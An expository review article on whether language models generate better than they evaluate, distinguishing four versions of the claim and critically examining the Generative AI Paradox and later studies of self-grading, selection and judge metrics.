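# Language models that generate better than they understand or evaluate

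## What it means to generate better than one evaluates

A large language model can both write text and judge it. Since 2023, several research groups have reported that models write better than they judge. In these reports, a model writes a good summary or solves a mathematics problem, but does worse than that success would suggest when asked to pick the right answer from a list, mark an answer right or wrong, or answer questions about its own text. People usually find judging easier than writing. Whether models reverse that order depends a lot on what is being compared, and researchers have used much the same description for at least four different comparisons.

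### One program, several jobs

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it, by giving a probability to every possible next word. After "So long and thanks for", for example, the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text, the computer draws a word at random according to those probabilities, which is called *sampling*, then adds it to the end and runs the model again. If it draws "all", the model then gives "the" a probability of 0.77. The probability of a longer string is the product of these probabilities, so the model will continue with "all the" about 34% of the time (0.44 × 0.77 ≈ 0.34).

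Strictly, the units are *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. In English, tokens are mostly whole words. In other languages they tend to be smaller. For example, Jurafsky and Martin count 27 tokens in a 12-word German title by Einstein.

A language model also answers questions by predicting the next word. Given "Who wrote 'The Origin of Species'?" and a marker that an answer should follow, a good model assigns a high probability to "Charles" and then to "Darwin", because answers tend to follow questions in its training text. Developers then train it further on many questions and instructions.

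One can test a model on the same piece of knowledge in several ways. In *generation*, the model produces an answer, a text, a program or an image in response to a request, as when it answers "What is the capital of Australia?" with "Canberra". In *selection*, it chooses the correct or best candidate from a set, such as Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne. The wrong candidates are *distractors*, and the difficulty of selection depends largely on them. "Banana" would be an easy distractor here, while Sydney is a harder one because it is wrong in a subtler way. In *grading*, the model says whether one given output is correct, or how good it is, as when it answers "Is Sydney the capital of Australia?" *Evaluation* covers both selection and grading. In *interrogation*, the model answers questions about the content of an output, often its own. For example, it might write a paragraph about Canberra and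 then be asked in which year, according to that paragraph, building began. Interrogation tests whether the model can use what a text contains, not whether it can tell good texts from bad.

### Why judging ought to be easier

In *The P vs NP problem*, the mathematician Anthony Bonato gives sudoku as an everyday example of a problem whose solutions are quick to check but slow to find. Filling in the grid can take an evening, while checking a completed one for repeated digits takes a minute or two. Most computer scientists believe that a large class of problems is like this.

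In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike (2022) generalized the observation into the principle that evaluation is easier than generation. He based a research plan on it, in which AI systems produce research on AI safety and people focus on judging the results. The principle is a strong regularity rather than a law of logic, and Leike gave exceptions. For example, it is easier to write your own signature than to tell whether a given squiggle is yours.

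For language models there is a proof of something close to it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, divide all plausible strings into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. They then make a classifier out of the model without asking it anything. They take the probability the model gives a string, and they count the string as valid if that probability exceeds 1/|E|, one divided by the number of possible errors. The test set is half valid strings, drawn as they occur in the training text, and half errors, drawn uniformly at random. They show that

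(rate of generated errors) ≥ 2 × (rate of misclassification) − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. They argue that δ is small after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a large body of text. The ratio |V|/|E| is small too wherever there are many ways to be wrong. With birthdays there are 364 wrong dates for every right one. A model whose probabilities misclassify 10% of birthday claims will therefore produce wrong birthdays at least about 20% of the time.

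This proof does not rule out the reversal. Its classifier uses the model's probabilities directly, and a model could pass that test while still answering "No" when asked whether its own correct answer is correct. The proof also uses random errors, whereas an examiner could use only hard distractors.

### Four claims under one description

The literature conflates different claims. In *RankAlign*, Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025) introduce a single "generator-validator gap" and cite for it both a study that compared models with people and a study that checked models against their own answers. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) complain that researchers speak of "the" gap in settings as different as recall, code and aesthetic judgment, with no shared vocabulary. Their own taxonomy sorts gaps by subject matter (facts, computation, taste). Sorting them by the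 comparison each study makes is just as important, because the same data can support one claim and refute another.

*The Generative AI Paradox* (West, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compares models with people. It proposes that if a human and a model generate equally well at some task, the human will show better understanding of it, by more than some margin ε. This is the *human-relative reversal*, in which a model evaluates, or answers questions about content, worse than a human who generates equally well. The claim would be false for a task if the model evaluated about as well as such a human. It doesn't depend on whether the model's evaluation score is above or below its own generation score, and testing it requires human scores.

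A stronger claim makes no comparison with humans. A *within-model reversal* occurs when a model scores lower at evaluation than at generation on the same items and the same scale. Davidson and colleagues ran a test of roughly this form on real facts and found the usual order, with the model better at evaluation than at generation. OpenAI's GPT 5.4 produced the right final score for basketball games from around 2013 50% of the time. When the researchers proposed a score, the model accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones, which gives a *balanced accuracy* (the average of the two rates) of 84%.

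Generation and evaluation scores can be compared directly only if they are on the same scale, as that definition requires. In *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?*, Zhang, Fu and Jin (2026) had GPT-4 solve school mathematics problems and also assess worked solutions to them. It solved 94.9% of the easier set but assessed only 46.4% of the solutions correctly. These scores are not on the same scale, because solving needed only the right final answer, while assessing needed the exact number of the earliest wrong step, or a verdict that there was none. On one harder problem, computing tan 315°, GPT-4 identified the same mistake as the human annotator but was marked wrong because it placed the mistake at step 3 instead of step 2. Even when both tasks are scored alike, guessing helps far more on a question with four options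 than on an open one, so raw scores need to be corrected for guessing before they are compared.

Both of these claims concern totals, whereas *item-level inconsistency* concerns single questions. It occurs when a model produces a correct answer and then rejects it, or accepts an answer that contradicts its own. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) opens with a clear example from September 2023, when ChatGPT answered "15" to "what is 7+8" but "False" when asked whether 7+8=15.

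A model that always answers "correct" would look perfectly consistent if it were only asked to judge its own answers. Li and colleagues prevented this in two ways. For some tasks, they asked the model for either a right answer or a deliberately wrong one, then checked whether its verdict matched the request. For others, they showed the model its answer and an alternative in random order and asked which was better. GPT-4 was consistent about 76% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The models tested are long out of date, but the design is still sound. However, the test can record an inconsistency when only the generation is at fault, as when a model tries to make a sentence funnier, fails, and then correctly prefers the original.

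Refuting a claim of item-level inconsistency requires showing that the model's verdicts fit its answers across many items. The fit need not be perfect, because sampling is random and a model may answer the same question differently on two occasions. Only contradictions beyond the rate this randomness produces are evidence about how the model judges. Consistency is also different from accuracy, since a model that gives a wrong answer and then approves it is consistent.

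The last claim is about a model's probabilities more than its generated answers. The claim is that the probability a model assigns to a string, read off by *direct probability measurement*, doesn't match the model's *stated judgment*, which is what it says when asked about the string. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) illustrates this with the fragment "The keys to the cabinet". The direct method compares the probabilities of "are" and "is" as the next word. The other method quotes the fragment and asks which word is most likely to come next. A model that did this second task perfectly would give the same probabilities with both methods, but this isn't guaranteed.

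A model's verdicts would refute the claim if they favoured the same strings as its probabilities, item after item, but high accuracy on both would not be enough. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 openly available models on pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. Most models did well whether measured by verdicts or by probabilities, but agreement between the two was only about 0.25, on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 means they always agree.

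Not every mismatch between what a model generates and how it evaluates is a fault. Rodriguez and colleagues found a clear contradiction in Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google. "Fruit" was its most probable continuation of "Olives are a kind of", but it answered "No" when asked whether olives are fruit. The model also agreed that poodles are mammals while giving "mammal" a rather low probability after "A poodle is a kind of". This second case is not a contradiction, because probabilities reflect what people tend to write as well as what is true, and most people would finish that sentence with "dog". Pairs such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" largely avoid this problem because the two sentences differ only in grammar.

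### The claims in numbers

Suppose a model and a human answer the same 100 questions twice, first by writing their own answers and then by selecting from a list of candidates. Both write 85 correct answers. The human then selects correctly 97 times and the model 88 times.

The human-relative reversal holds if nine points is more than the margin set beforehand, because the model equals the human at generation but scores nine points lower at selection. The within-model reversal does not hold, because the model scores 88 at selection and 85 at generation. A headline that the model "generates better than it evaluates" would therefore be wrong about the model alone, though the data do show something odd about it compared with the human. The totals show very little about item-level inconsistency. The model selected wrongly on 12 questions, and it could have answered anywhere from none to all of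 them correctly.

Suppose a second model writes 80 correct answers and 20 wrong ones, then grades all 100. It rejects every wrong answer, but it also rejects 20 of the correct ones and accepts only the other 60. It therefore grades 80 of the 100 answers correctly. Its generation and grading accuracy are both 80%, so there is no within-model reversal, even though it rejected a quarter of its own correct answers.

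A grader that approved everything would also get 80 of the 100 verdicts right, because 80 of the answers are correct. Balanced accuracy separates the two graders by averaging the share of correct answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. The severe grader accepts 75% of the correct answers and rejects all the wrong ones, so it scores 87.5%, while the grader that approves everything scores 50%. Both graders tie with the model's generation score on plain accuracy, but on balanced accuracy the severe grader scores above it and the other far below. The choice of score can therefore determine whether a reversal appears. Neither case measures internal probabilities, so neither can show whether they differ from the model's stated judgments.

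| Claim | Test it needs | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Human-relative reversal | The model and people who generate equally well both do the evaluation or interrogation | The model does about as well as those people |
| Within-model reversal | One model generates and evaluates on the same items, with scores on the same scale | The evaluation score equals or exceeds the generation score |
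| Item-level inconsistency | The model judges its own answers and answers that contradict them, one item at a time | Verdicts fit the answers, apart from the variation that repeated sampling produces |
| Mismatch between stated judgments and internal probabilities | Researchers read off the probabilities of strings and also ask the model about the same strings | Verdicts and probabilities favour the same strings |

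## The generative AI paradox and the experiments behind it

The claim that models understand less well than people who generate equally well comes from *The Generative AI Paradox*. Fourteen researchers, mostly at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, released the paper in October 2023 and presented it in 2024 at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Its subtitle, "What It Can Create, It May Not Understand", plays on the physicist Richard Feynman's line "What I cannot create, I do not understand."

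The study is now mainly of historical interest because none of its models is current. It used the July to September 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for text. It used Midjourney to generate images and separate systems (CLIP, OpenCLIP, BLIP-2 and the chatbots Bard and BingChat) to analyze them.

### What the hypothesis requires

Let g be a score for generation on some task t, and u a score for understanding. The hypothesis is

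g(human, t) = g(generator, t) ⟹ u(human, t) − u(understander, t) > ε

This formula expresses the human-relative reversal. The margin ε is how much better than the model people must be at understanding. The formula does not compare the model's generation score with its understanding score.

West and colleagues ask only that ε be "reasonably large" and never give it a value. In practice, they count a task in favour of the hypothesis if the model equals or beats people at generation but scores below them at understanding. People and models rarely tie exactly, so this rule includes tasks where people generate worse than the model but understand better. The reasoning is that if those people could generate as well as the model, they would understand even more. This is plausible, but it assumes that people who get better at generation also get better at understanding.

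The formula names a "generator" and an "understander" because these can be different programs. The October 2023 version used a single "model" for both, but the published version separates them, with a footnote explaining that the hypothesis doesn't require one model to do both jobs. The team needed separate models for images because it judged that image generators understand images less well than dedicated systems do. But with separate models, the hypothesis describes the state of the field in 2023, when the best image generators outdid most people and the best image-understanding systems did not, rather than a gap between two abilities within a single system.

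The team uses "understanding" to mean only what a test can demonstrate, and it tested for this in two ways, selection and interrogation. It compares interrogation to an oral examination, in which a student answers questions about work already handed in.

### Choosing among written answers

The selection experiments in language used 500 items from each of 13 existing datasets, which covered commonsense questions, logical inference, dialogue, reading comprehension and summarization. The model wrote its own answer in the generation version, and in the selection version it had to pick the reference answer (the correct one supplied with the dataset) from a list.

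One item comes from FaithDial, a collection of conversations in which each reply must stick to a given piece of information. In this item, the information is that waves suitable for surfing occur mainly in the ocean but also in lakes and rivers, and a speaker who is afraid of sharks asks whether there are any waves outside the ocean. The model wrote the next reply for the generation task and chose among four replies for the selection task. One of the four mentions standing waves in lakes and rivers, and another is a question about who first climbed "it".

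Three crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk voted on whether each written answer was acceptable. Workers also took the selection tests, which provided the human selection scores. On 10 of the 13 datasets, at least one of the two models scored above humans at generation and below them at selection. On 7 of those, both models did. A narrow shortfall counts the same as a wide one in this tally.

The workers then compared GPT-4's answers with the human-written reference answers and often preferred GPT-4's. Those who did tended to find them longer, more elegant and more informative, while those who preferred the human answers liked their brevity. West and colleagues take this as a sign that the models' advantage in generation is even larger than the correctness scores suggest. However, this added advantage is in style, since both sets of answers scored high on correctness.

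The most striking result came from XSUM, a dataset of documents with very short summaries. GPT-4 picked the right summary 100% of the time when the distractors were summaries of other documents, but only 19% of the time when they were hard distractors. To make these, the researchers replaced up to two entities in the source text, such as names, with others of the same type from the same document, then had GPT-4 write a summary from the altered text. The resulting summaries were fluent and on topic but wrong in a detail.

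Each item had three distractors, so guessing would score 25% on average. Over 500 items, guessing would produce a score as low as 19% only about once in a thousand tries. GPT-4 therefore systematically favoured the wrong options rather than merely failing to tell them from the right one.

One possible explanation is that GPT-4 chose summaries partly by style. It had written all three wrong summaries, and a person had written the right one. If GPT-4 favours prose like its own, or just longer and more informative summaries, it could score below chance even if it has no special trouble checking facts. Style didn't mislead people in the same way, since their accuracy stayed high when the distractors got harder. But the experiment can't separate a bias towards a style from a failure to compare details with the document. A better version would have had GPT-4 write the correct option too, from the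 unaltered text.

The evidence for this result is also limited, because the team made hard distractors for only two of the 13 datasets, XSUM and FaithDial, and the fall was much smaller on FaithDial. According to West and colleagues, the models made most of their mistakes when the candidates were long and difficult, as in summaries of long documents.

XSUM is still the closest the study comes to a within-model reversal, because GPT-4 wrote acceptable summaries far more often than it selected the right one. But the two rates are on different scales, since a written summary only had to be acceptable to a worker, while selecting correctly meant avoiding three planted errors.

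The team also plotted selection scores against generation scores, with one point per dataset. The human line is steeper than GPT-4's, and the researchers conclude that the two abilities are more tightly linked in people. The experiment's design alone could produce this result, because both human scores depend on the same reference answers. The human generation score is the share of these answers that workers found acceptable, and the selection test asks workers to choose them. If a dataset has poor reference answers, workers will reject more of them and also choose them less often, so both scores will fall. GPT-4's generation score depends instead on answers that GPT-4 wrote, which never appear in the selection test.

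### Choosing among images

For images, the team gave Midjourney 100 prompts from each of four sets. COCO has captions of ordinary photographs, PaintSkill tests particular objects, their number and their positions, T2ICompBench tests combinations of attributes and relationships, and DrawBench includes long prompts and rare words. Midjourney generates four images per prompt, and the team scored the four together, since a user would keep the best one.

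CLIP and OpenCLIP, which rate how well an image matches a caption, then chose between a successful image and a distractor. An easy distractor was a successful image for a different prompt. A hard one was a failed image for the same prompt, with a subtle mistake. OpenCLIP's accuracy fell from about 100% on easy pairs to about 69% on hard ones, where guessing would give 50%. People scored 100% on every set of easy pairs. The table gives figures for the OpenCLIP version that the paper features.

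| Prompts | Midjourney: prompts drawn correctly | OpenCLIP: easy pairs | OpenCLIP: hard pairs | People: hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 85.0% | 100% | 63.5% | 85.7% |
| PaintSkill | 80.4% | 99.7% | 70.8% | 98.6% |
| T2ICompBench | 71.2% | 100% | 69.0% | 94.0% |
| DrawBench | 62.6% | 100% | 69.0% | 100% |

The study's overall selection scores are plain averages of the easy and hard results. For this version of OpenCLIP they range from 82% to 85%, above Midjourney's success rate on every set except COCO. West and colleagues therefore report that generation lagged behind selection in images, with no sign of a within-model reversal.

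But which system scores higher depends on the mix of easy and hard pairs. OpenCLIP beats Midjourney on all four sets when only easy pairs are counted, but trails it on three when only hard pairs are counted. OpenCLIP could also score 50% by guessing, while Midjourney had no equivalent baseline. Because the two are separate systems, comparing them cannot show whether a single model generates better than it understands.

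The human scores in this comparison are somewhat inflated because the researchers asked three workers to check each distractor and kept only those on which the workers agreed. This is a sensible way to remove faulty items, but it also removes items that people find confusing, and no similar filter removed the ones that confused OpenCLIP. Still, the gap on hard pairs is 22 to 31 points, which seems too large for the filter alone to explain. The tests were small, with 52 hard pairs from COCO and 42 from DrawBench.

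### Asking models about what they had made

To question the language models about their own output, the team reversed the task in three of the datasets. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 received a known answer, wrote a passage that should lead to it, and then had to pick that answer from a list. With XSUM, the model received a summary, wrote an article to go with it, and then chose the best summary of its own article. With Mutual+, a dialogue dataset, it wrote the earlier part of a conversation and then chose the next line. With HellaSwag, a commonsense dataset, it wrote the context before a given sentence and then chose the sentence that came next. The researchers used only passages that people had judged correct, and they gave the model the passage when it answered.

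Both models made frequent mistakes, and people consistently did better. This comparison is more direct than most in the study because the people and the models answered the same questions about the same passages. However, it mainly tests reading and doesn't depend on who wrote the passage. A model that reads its own article badly would presumably read other articles badly too. The wrong options also came from the original datasets, so some may have suited the new passage better than the old one, though the high human scores suggest this problem was not widespread.

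An appendix adds three stories by GPT-4, with questions that the researchers wrote by hand. They were looking for simple questions that GPT-4 would get wrong, so the examples illustrate the errors without showing how common they were. In one story, about three scientists who build a spaceship, GPT-4 clearly contradicted itself. It answered that the scientists had studied blueprints before deciding to build the spaceship, but when asked why they had done so, it answered that they were planning to build it.

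Other examples are debatable. When asked about a story in which three friends build a house, GPT-4 answered that Bob, the architect, had sketched the house once. The researchers marked this as an error because the story mentions years of sketching designs. But the story attributes those years to the three friends together and describes only one sketch by Bob.

The same appendix contains a test with the opposite result. GPT-4 had to write under strict rules, such as a sentence of exactly 82 characters or a paragraph in which every sentence begins with the word "soft". It made 50 attempts at each of 13 kinds of task and then judged whether its own text obeyed the rules. It was often better at judging than at writing. West and colleagues suggest that precise rules are easy to check but hard to write under.

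This test measures grading, although the paper classifies it as interrogation, and it is the only experiment in the study in which a model graded its own work. The models tended to evaluate better than they generated, which is the usual order. This result is reported in an appendix but deserves more attention.

For images, the researchers drew 25 prompts from each of four sets, had Midjourney illustrate them, and asked the image-reading systems 1,871 questions about the images, such as whether an object was present, what it looked like and where it was. Human annotators supplied the answer key, and other people scored 96% to 98% against it. The best version of BLIP-2 scored 85% to 91%, BingChat 80% to 87%, and Bard 56% to 74%. BingChat and Bard sometimes refused images with people in them, so their scores cover only the questions they answered.

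Some of the mistakes were odd. One system was shown a baseball player waiting for a pitch and asked "Is this a batter?" It answered no, because batter is a mixture of flour and fluid used in cooking.

West and colleagues were surprised that the simpler image-reading systems came closer to people than the chatbots did. BLIP-2 was about 5 points behind people on COCO images, while Bard was 40 points behind on DrawBench images. Midjourney drew all of the images, so differences between BLIP-2 and Bard reflect how well each could read an image and aren't evidence about whether Midjourney understood what it drew. The generation scores are also rough, since Midjourney succeeded on 52% of the PaintSkill prompts here but 80% in the larger selection experiment.

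### From the scores to the conclusion

The argument has three premises: the models generate at least as well as people, people who can generate that well also understand what they generate, and the models do worse than people on tests of understanding. It concludes that the models' ability to generate does not depend on understanding the way people's does. The experiments give good evidence that the models score lower on the tests, but the rest of the argument is much less secure.

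To compare the models' text generation with people's, the study used the datasets' reference answers as the human answers. The workers who took the selection tests had not written these answers, so nobody in the study has both a generation score and a selection score, although the hypothesis is about such people. Reference answers may also be a poor sample of human ability, because someone who writes the correct option for a multiple-choice test needs it to be right but has little reason to make it impressive. To test the hypothesis directly, the researchers could have asked workers to write answers to some items and select answers on others, then looked at those who wrote as well as GPT-4.

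West and colleagues did not measure how well people generate images. They assumed that the average person would do worse than Midjourney because the average person could not match its style, but they scored Midjourney on whether the image matched the prompt. Most people could draw a recognisable pencil sketch for one of the captions, "A sheep on the left of a lamp". A crude drawing would look worse than Midjourney's image but could easily get full marks for matching the prompt. On DrawBench, where Midjourney succeeded on only 63% of prompts, people might well have scored higher. If so, the vision experiments would not meet the hypothesis's starting condition.

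**Do people understand what they generate?** The researchers assumed that people can answer simple questions about their own writing almost perfectly, so they skipped the complicated process of collecting such writing. The assumption is reasonable for short passages, since writers know what they meant. The measured result doesn't depend on it, because people understood GPT-4's passages better than GPT-4 did. However, the study lacks evidence about people who write as well as GPT-4. The researchers note that their workers were not experts and might have struggled to produce such text. They expect experts to understand the passages even better, which would strengthen their case, but they did not test any.

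**Had the models seen the answers?** Companies do not disclose everything in their training data, so GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 may have met these datasets before. West and colleagues reply that the passages in the interrogation experiments were new, which is a sound point. They also argue that earlier exposure should affect generation and selection in similar ways, but they did not test this, and it is open to doubt. Remembering an answer might help a model more when it has to write one than when it can see four options, one of which is obviously right. That would raise the generation scores more than the selection scores and so help to produce the pattern. But memory can't easily explain the 19% on XSUM, because a model that had memorised the reference summary should have been able to pick it out.

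Even if it were measured perfectly, a gap between generation and understanding would not show that generation doesn't depend on understanding. A model could rely on understanding that is real but patchier than a person's, and it would then write well and still miss details that people catch. GPT-4 scored 100% on XSUM with easy distractors, which shows that it had some grasp of what the documents were about. To show that generation doesn't depend on understanding, researchers would need to change how well a model understands something and see whether its writing changes too. The study only compares scores across tasks. It suggests several explanations based on how models are trained, but only as hypotheses for others to test.

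The remaining result is narrower than the paradox in the title but still notable. In 2023, people were more reliable than GPT-4 at choosing among answers and at reading GPT-4's own passages, even though they often preferred GPT-4's writing to human writing.

### Later tests

West and colleagues predicted that weaker models would show the paradox more strongly, as GPT-3.5 often did compared with GPT-4. If that trend continues, models stronger than GPT-4 should show it less. Nobody seems to have rerun the full design, with its human scores, on models from 2025 or 2026, so it is unclear whether a current model would still score below people on those 13 datasets.

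Later studies have mostly compared models with themselves rather than with people. *The Generative AI Paradox on Evaluation* (2024) applied the idea to grading, with an example in which GPT-4 answers a question correctly and then misjudges the same answer. In *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether models are better at choosing among answers they have generated than at generating an answer. Models would need this advantage to improve their work using only their own judgment. The models tested were not reliably better at choosing. This counts against the assumption that a model will always find judging easier than generating, but it doesn't show that judging is harder, since the two abilities could be about equal.

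More recent models have often shown the ordinary order, evaluating better than they generate. Davidson and colleagues found this when they tested GPT 5.4 on basketball scores. In *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, Sieker and Zarrieß (2026) tested models on pragmatics, the study of how context affects what people mean and what it is appropriate to say. They compared 14 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, as "speakers" who produce language and as "listeners" who judge it, on the same underlying items. Many of the models did substantially better as listeners.

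The set-up of their tasks can greatly affect the results. In one task, a question contains a false assumption, as in "How old is the current king of France?" A good speaker has to notice the false assumption and object to it. The listener's prompt stated the assumption, so the listener only had to judge whether a given reply had accepted it, which is much easier. This task covered only three models, which did not include GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5.

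In another task, the speaker filled a gap in a sentence with one of two words given in the prompt, such as "the" or "a", which is closer to selection than to free generation. In a third, the speaker had to supply a colour that made a conclusion follow logically, and the listener had to judge whether a completed conclusion followed.

Sieker and Zarrieß also tested whether models generated better on the items they had judged correctly. For each model, they took the share of items it got right as a speaker among those it had judged correctly, and subtracted the same share among those it had misjudged. Correct judgments did not reliably predict successful generation, so the two abilities were only weakly aligned even in models that judged well. This resembles the loose link that West and colleagues reported for GPT-4, although here models were usually better at judging than at generating. Sieker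 and Zarrieß did not have people do both tasks on the same items, so their results don't show whether the link is any looser in models than in people.

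## Solving a question and misjudging its answer

A simple way to test whether a model solves questions better than it judges answers is to have it do both on the same questions. In such tests from 2023 and 2024, models seemed to judge worse than they solved, or no better. Much of that result came from how the researchers scored the judging. Stronger and more recent models usually judge better than they solve, although they still accept too many wrong answers, particularly their own.

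### Marking trivia answers

*The Generative AI Paradox in Evaluation* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2024) tested four models on 905 trivia questions from the TriviaQA collection. The models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM-2 and Vicuna-13b, a small open model, and all four are now long out of date. The researchers marked the answers by hand. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-2 then each graded the other models' answers without seeing the answer key.

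Each judge first wrote its own marking scheme. It then labelled every answer "correct", "partially correct", "incorrect" or "I don't know". If it chose "partially correct", it then had to choose between "correct" and "incorrect". The accuracy figures exclude the "I don't know" verdicts.

GPT-4 answered 88% of the questions correctly but graded the other models' answers with an average accuracy of 80%. GPT-3.5 scored 79% at answering and 62% at grading. PaLM-2 was better at grading (70%) than at answering (66%), which is the usual order.

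Most of the shortfall came from Vicuna's answers. GPT-4 graded GPT-3.5's and PaLM-2's answers with 88% and 87% accuracy, about equal to its own answering score, but graded Vicuna's with only 64%. GPT-3.5's accuracy was 77% to 78% on the other two models and 33% on Vicuna. Vicuna often answered a question and then invented further questions, or listed options without choosing one. The researchers counted a correct answer as correct even if irrelevant text followed it. The judges did not have that rule, and GPT-4's own marking scheme classed answers with irrelevant details as "partially correct". Some of the disagreement was therefore probably about how to mark messy answers rather than about the facts.

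The evidence that models are inconsistent on individual questions is firmer. GPT-4 failed to mark about 7.7% of its own correct answers as correct, and GPT-3.5 failed to mark 18%, mostly because it replied "I don't know". Random sampling was turned off, so chance variation explains little of this. But GPT-4's 7.7% also includes replies of "partially correct" and "I don't know", which are milder than calling a correct answer wrong.

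### How the most lenient judge got the best score

Oh and colleagues also analysed separately the questions that the judge itself had answered correctly, where it should have been able to recognise a wrong answer. They scored the judges with F1, a common measure for classifiers, and PaLM-2 did best with 0.88, followed by GPT-3.5 with 0.86 and GPT-4 with 0.85. The counts behind those scores suggest the opposite ranking.

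| Judge | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Balanced accuracy | F1 | F1 from approving everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 79% | 80% | 79.1% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| GPT-3.5 | 86% | 32% | 58.6% | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| PaLM-2 | 91% | 16% | 53.5% | 0.88 | 0.91 |

PaLM-2 accepted 1,450 of 1,600 correct answers, but it also accepted 262 of 313 wrong ones. Its balanced accuracy was 53.5%, barely above chance. GPT-4 rejected more correct answers than PaLM-2 did, but it caught 460 of 578 wrong ones. (PaLM-2's total of 1,913 verdicts is a little higher than its answering score should allow, so its rates may be slightly off.)

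The formula for F1 explains why it favours the lenient judge:

F1 = 2a / (2a + b + c)

Here a is the number of correct answers accepted, b the number of wrong answers accepted and c the number of correct answers rejected. Rejecting a wrong answer helps only by keeping b down, and b can't get very large when five answers in six are correct. Rejecting a correct answer both lowers a and raises c. When most answers are correct, a judge can therefore get a high F1 by accepting nearly everything. A judge that accepted all 1,913 answers would have scored 0.91, which is higher than PaLM-2's score.

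Plain accuracy hides the difference too. On these counts PaLM-2 gave the right verdict 78.5% of the time and GPT-4 78.8%.

In the overall results, PaLM-2 was the only judge that appeared to grade better than it answered, and it was the worst of the three judges. It graded GPT-3.5's answers with 79% accuracy, but 79% of those answers were correct, so marking every answer correct would have been just as accurate.

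A lenient model can also appear consistent. PaLM-2 withheld approval from only about 4% of its own correct answers, compared with 7.7% for GPT-4, but it also approved many wrong answers. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) measured how often ten frontier models endorse their own output, and they acknowledge that their measure doesn't fully separate consistency from a tendency to say yes.

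### Choosing among a model's own answers

Jiang and colleagues had a good solution to the problem of comparing scores on different scales. In their test, a model answers each question several times, with enough randomness for the answers to differ. The generation score is the average score of one answer drawn at random from this set. The model then sees the whole set and picks the answer it considers best, and the selection score is the average score of its picks. The researchers subtract one from the other:

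D = selection score − generation score

Both scores come from the same candidates and the same marking, so they have the same minimum and maximum. If the model chooses no better than a random draw, D is zero.

The researchers tested 14 models on school mathematics, trivia, questions that invite common misconceptions, and general instructions. By their count, 54 of 56 tests showed no statistically significant gain from selection. The two exceptions were on TriviaQA, where LLaMA-2 70B gained 3.2 points and GPT-3.5 gained 2.1. The largest change was LLaMA-2 7B's drop from 37.1 to 20.2 on TriviaQA. The strongest models scored slightly higher with selection on most tasks. GPT-4-turbo, for example, went from 93.6 to 94.3 in mathematics and from 77.4 to 79.1 on the misconception questions.

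These results don't establish a reversal. In most cases, the researchers couldn't rule out the hypothesis that D is zero or less, but D could still be small and positive. They also didn't test whether the negative values were statistically significant.

The design also sets an unusual standard for a reversal. A model with no ability to judge would score zero, so it has to choose worse than a random draw to score clearly below zero. That could happen if the model systematically prefers wrong answers, but invalid replies could also lower its score. LLaMA-2 7B failed to name a valid candidate in 25.8% of its replies on TriviaQA, and the researchers gave each of these replies the score of the worst candidate. If the invalid replies were spread evenly over the questions, this rule alone could account for up to 9.6 of the 16.9 points lost. When the researchers asked the model to copy out its chosen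 answer instead of giving a number, its score rose to 29.3, even though 28.0% of its replies were still invalid.

LLaMA-2 7B also has a large effect on the averages. Without it, the average D on TriviaQA would have been about +0.2 instead of about −1.0.

The chat versions of LLaMA-2 are better candidates for a real reversal. In mathematics they lost 2.8 to 5.9 points, and adding more examples to the prompt did not reliably help. But 13.1% of the 13B model's replies were invalid, which could explain more than half of its 5.5-point loss.

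### How much selection can gain

Selecting among a model's candidate answers can only help on questions where some candidates are right and some are wrong. Suppose a model answers 100 questions several times each. On 70 questions every candidate is right, on 20 every candidate is wrong, and on the remaining 10 half are right and half are wrong. Picking candidates at random scores 70 + 5 = 75. A judge that picks a right answer on 70% of the mixed questions scores 70 + 7 = 77, and a perfect judge scores 80.

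This judge gains only 2 points, even though it is clearly better than chance when it has both right and wrong answers to choose from. A gain that small is hard to detect. In Jiang and colleagues' mathematics test of 1,319 problems, LLaMA-2 70B gained 2.2 points, which was not significant (p = 0.12).

It is more informative to report the share of the available gain that a judge recovers:

(selection score − generation score) / (best possible score − generation score)

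In the example, this is 2/5, or 40%.

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) used this measure on tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer, such as configuring a system or repairing a code repository. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, made 32 attempts at each of 100 tasks. Its average attempt succeeded 42.0% of the time, and choosing the best attempt at each task would have raised this to 85.0%. That left 43 points to gain, compared with 5 in the example above. When Qwen3.5-9B chose among its own attempts, it scored 54.2%, recovering 28% of the available gain. GLM-5.2, a much stronger model, recovered 53% when choosing among the same attempts.

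By Jiang and colleagues' measure, even a small current model can select much better than it generates. But it still misses most of the gain available from selection, seemingly in part because it scores attempts too leniently. On one harder task, Qwen3.5-9B succeeded in only one of its 32 attempts but scored 31 of them as successes. GLM-5.2 picked out the successful attempt every time.

*V1* (2026) reports that a judge that scores candidate solutions one at a time often gives most of them 10 out of 10, which makes the scores useless for choosing between them. Its method instead has the model compare candidates in pairs. This helped most on hard problems, where the model's solutions varied most.

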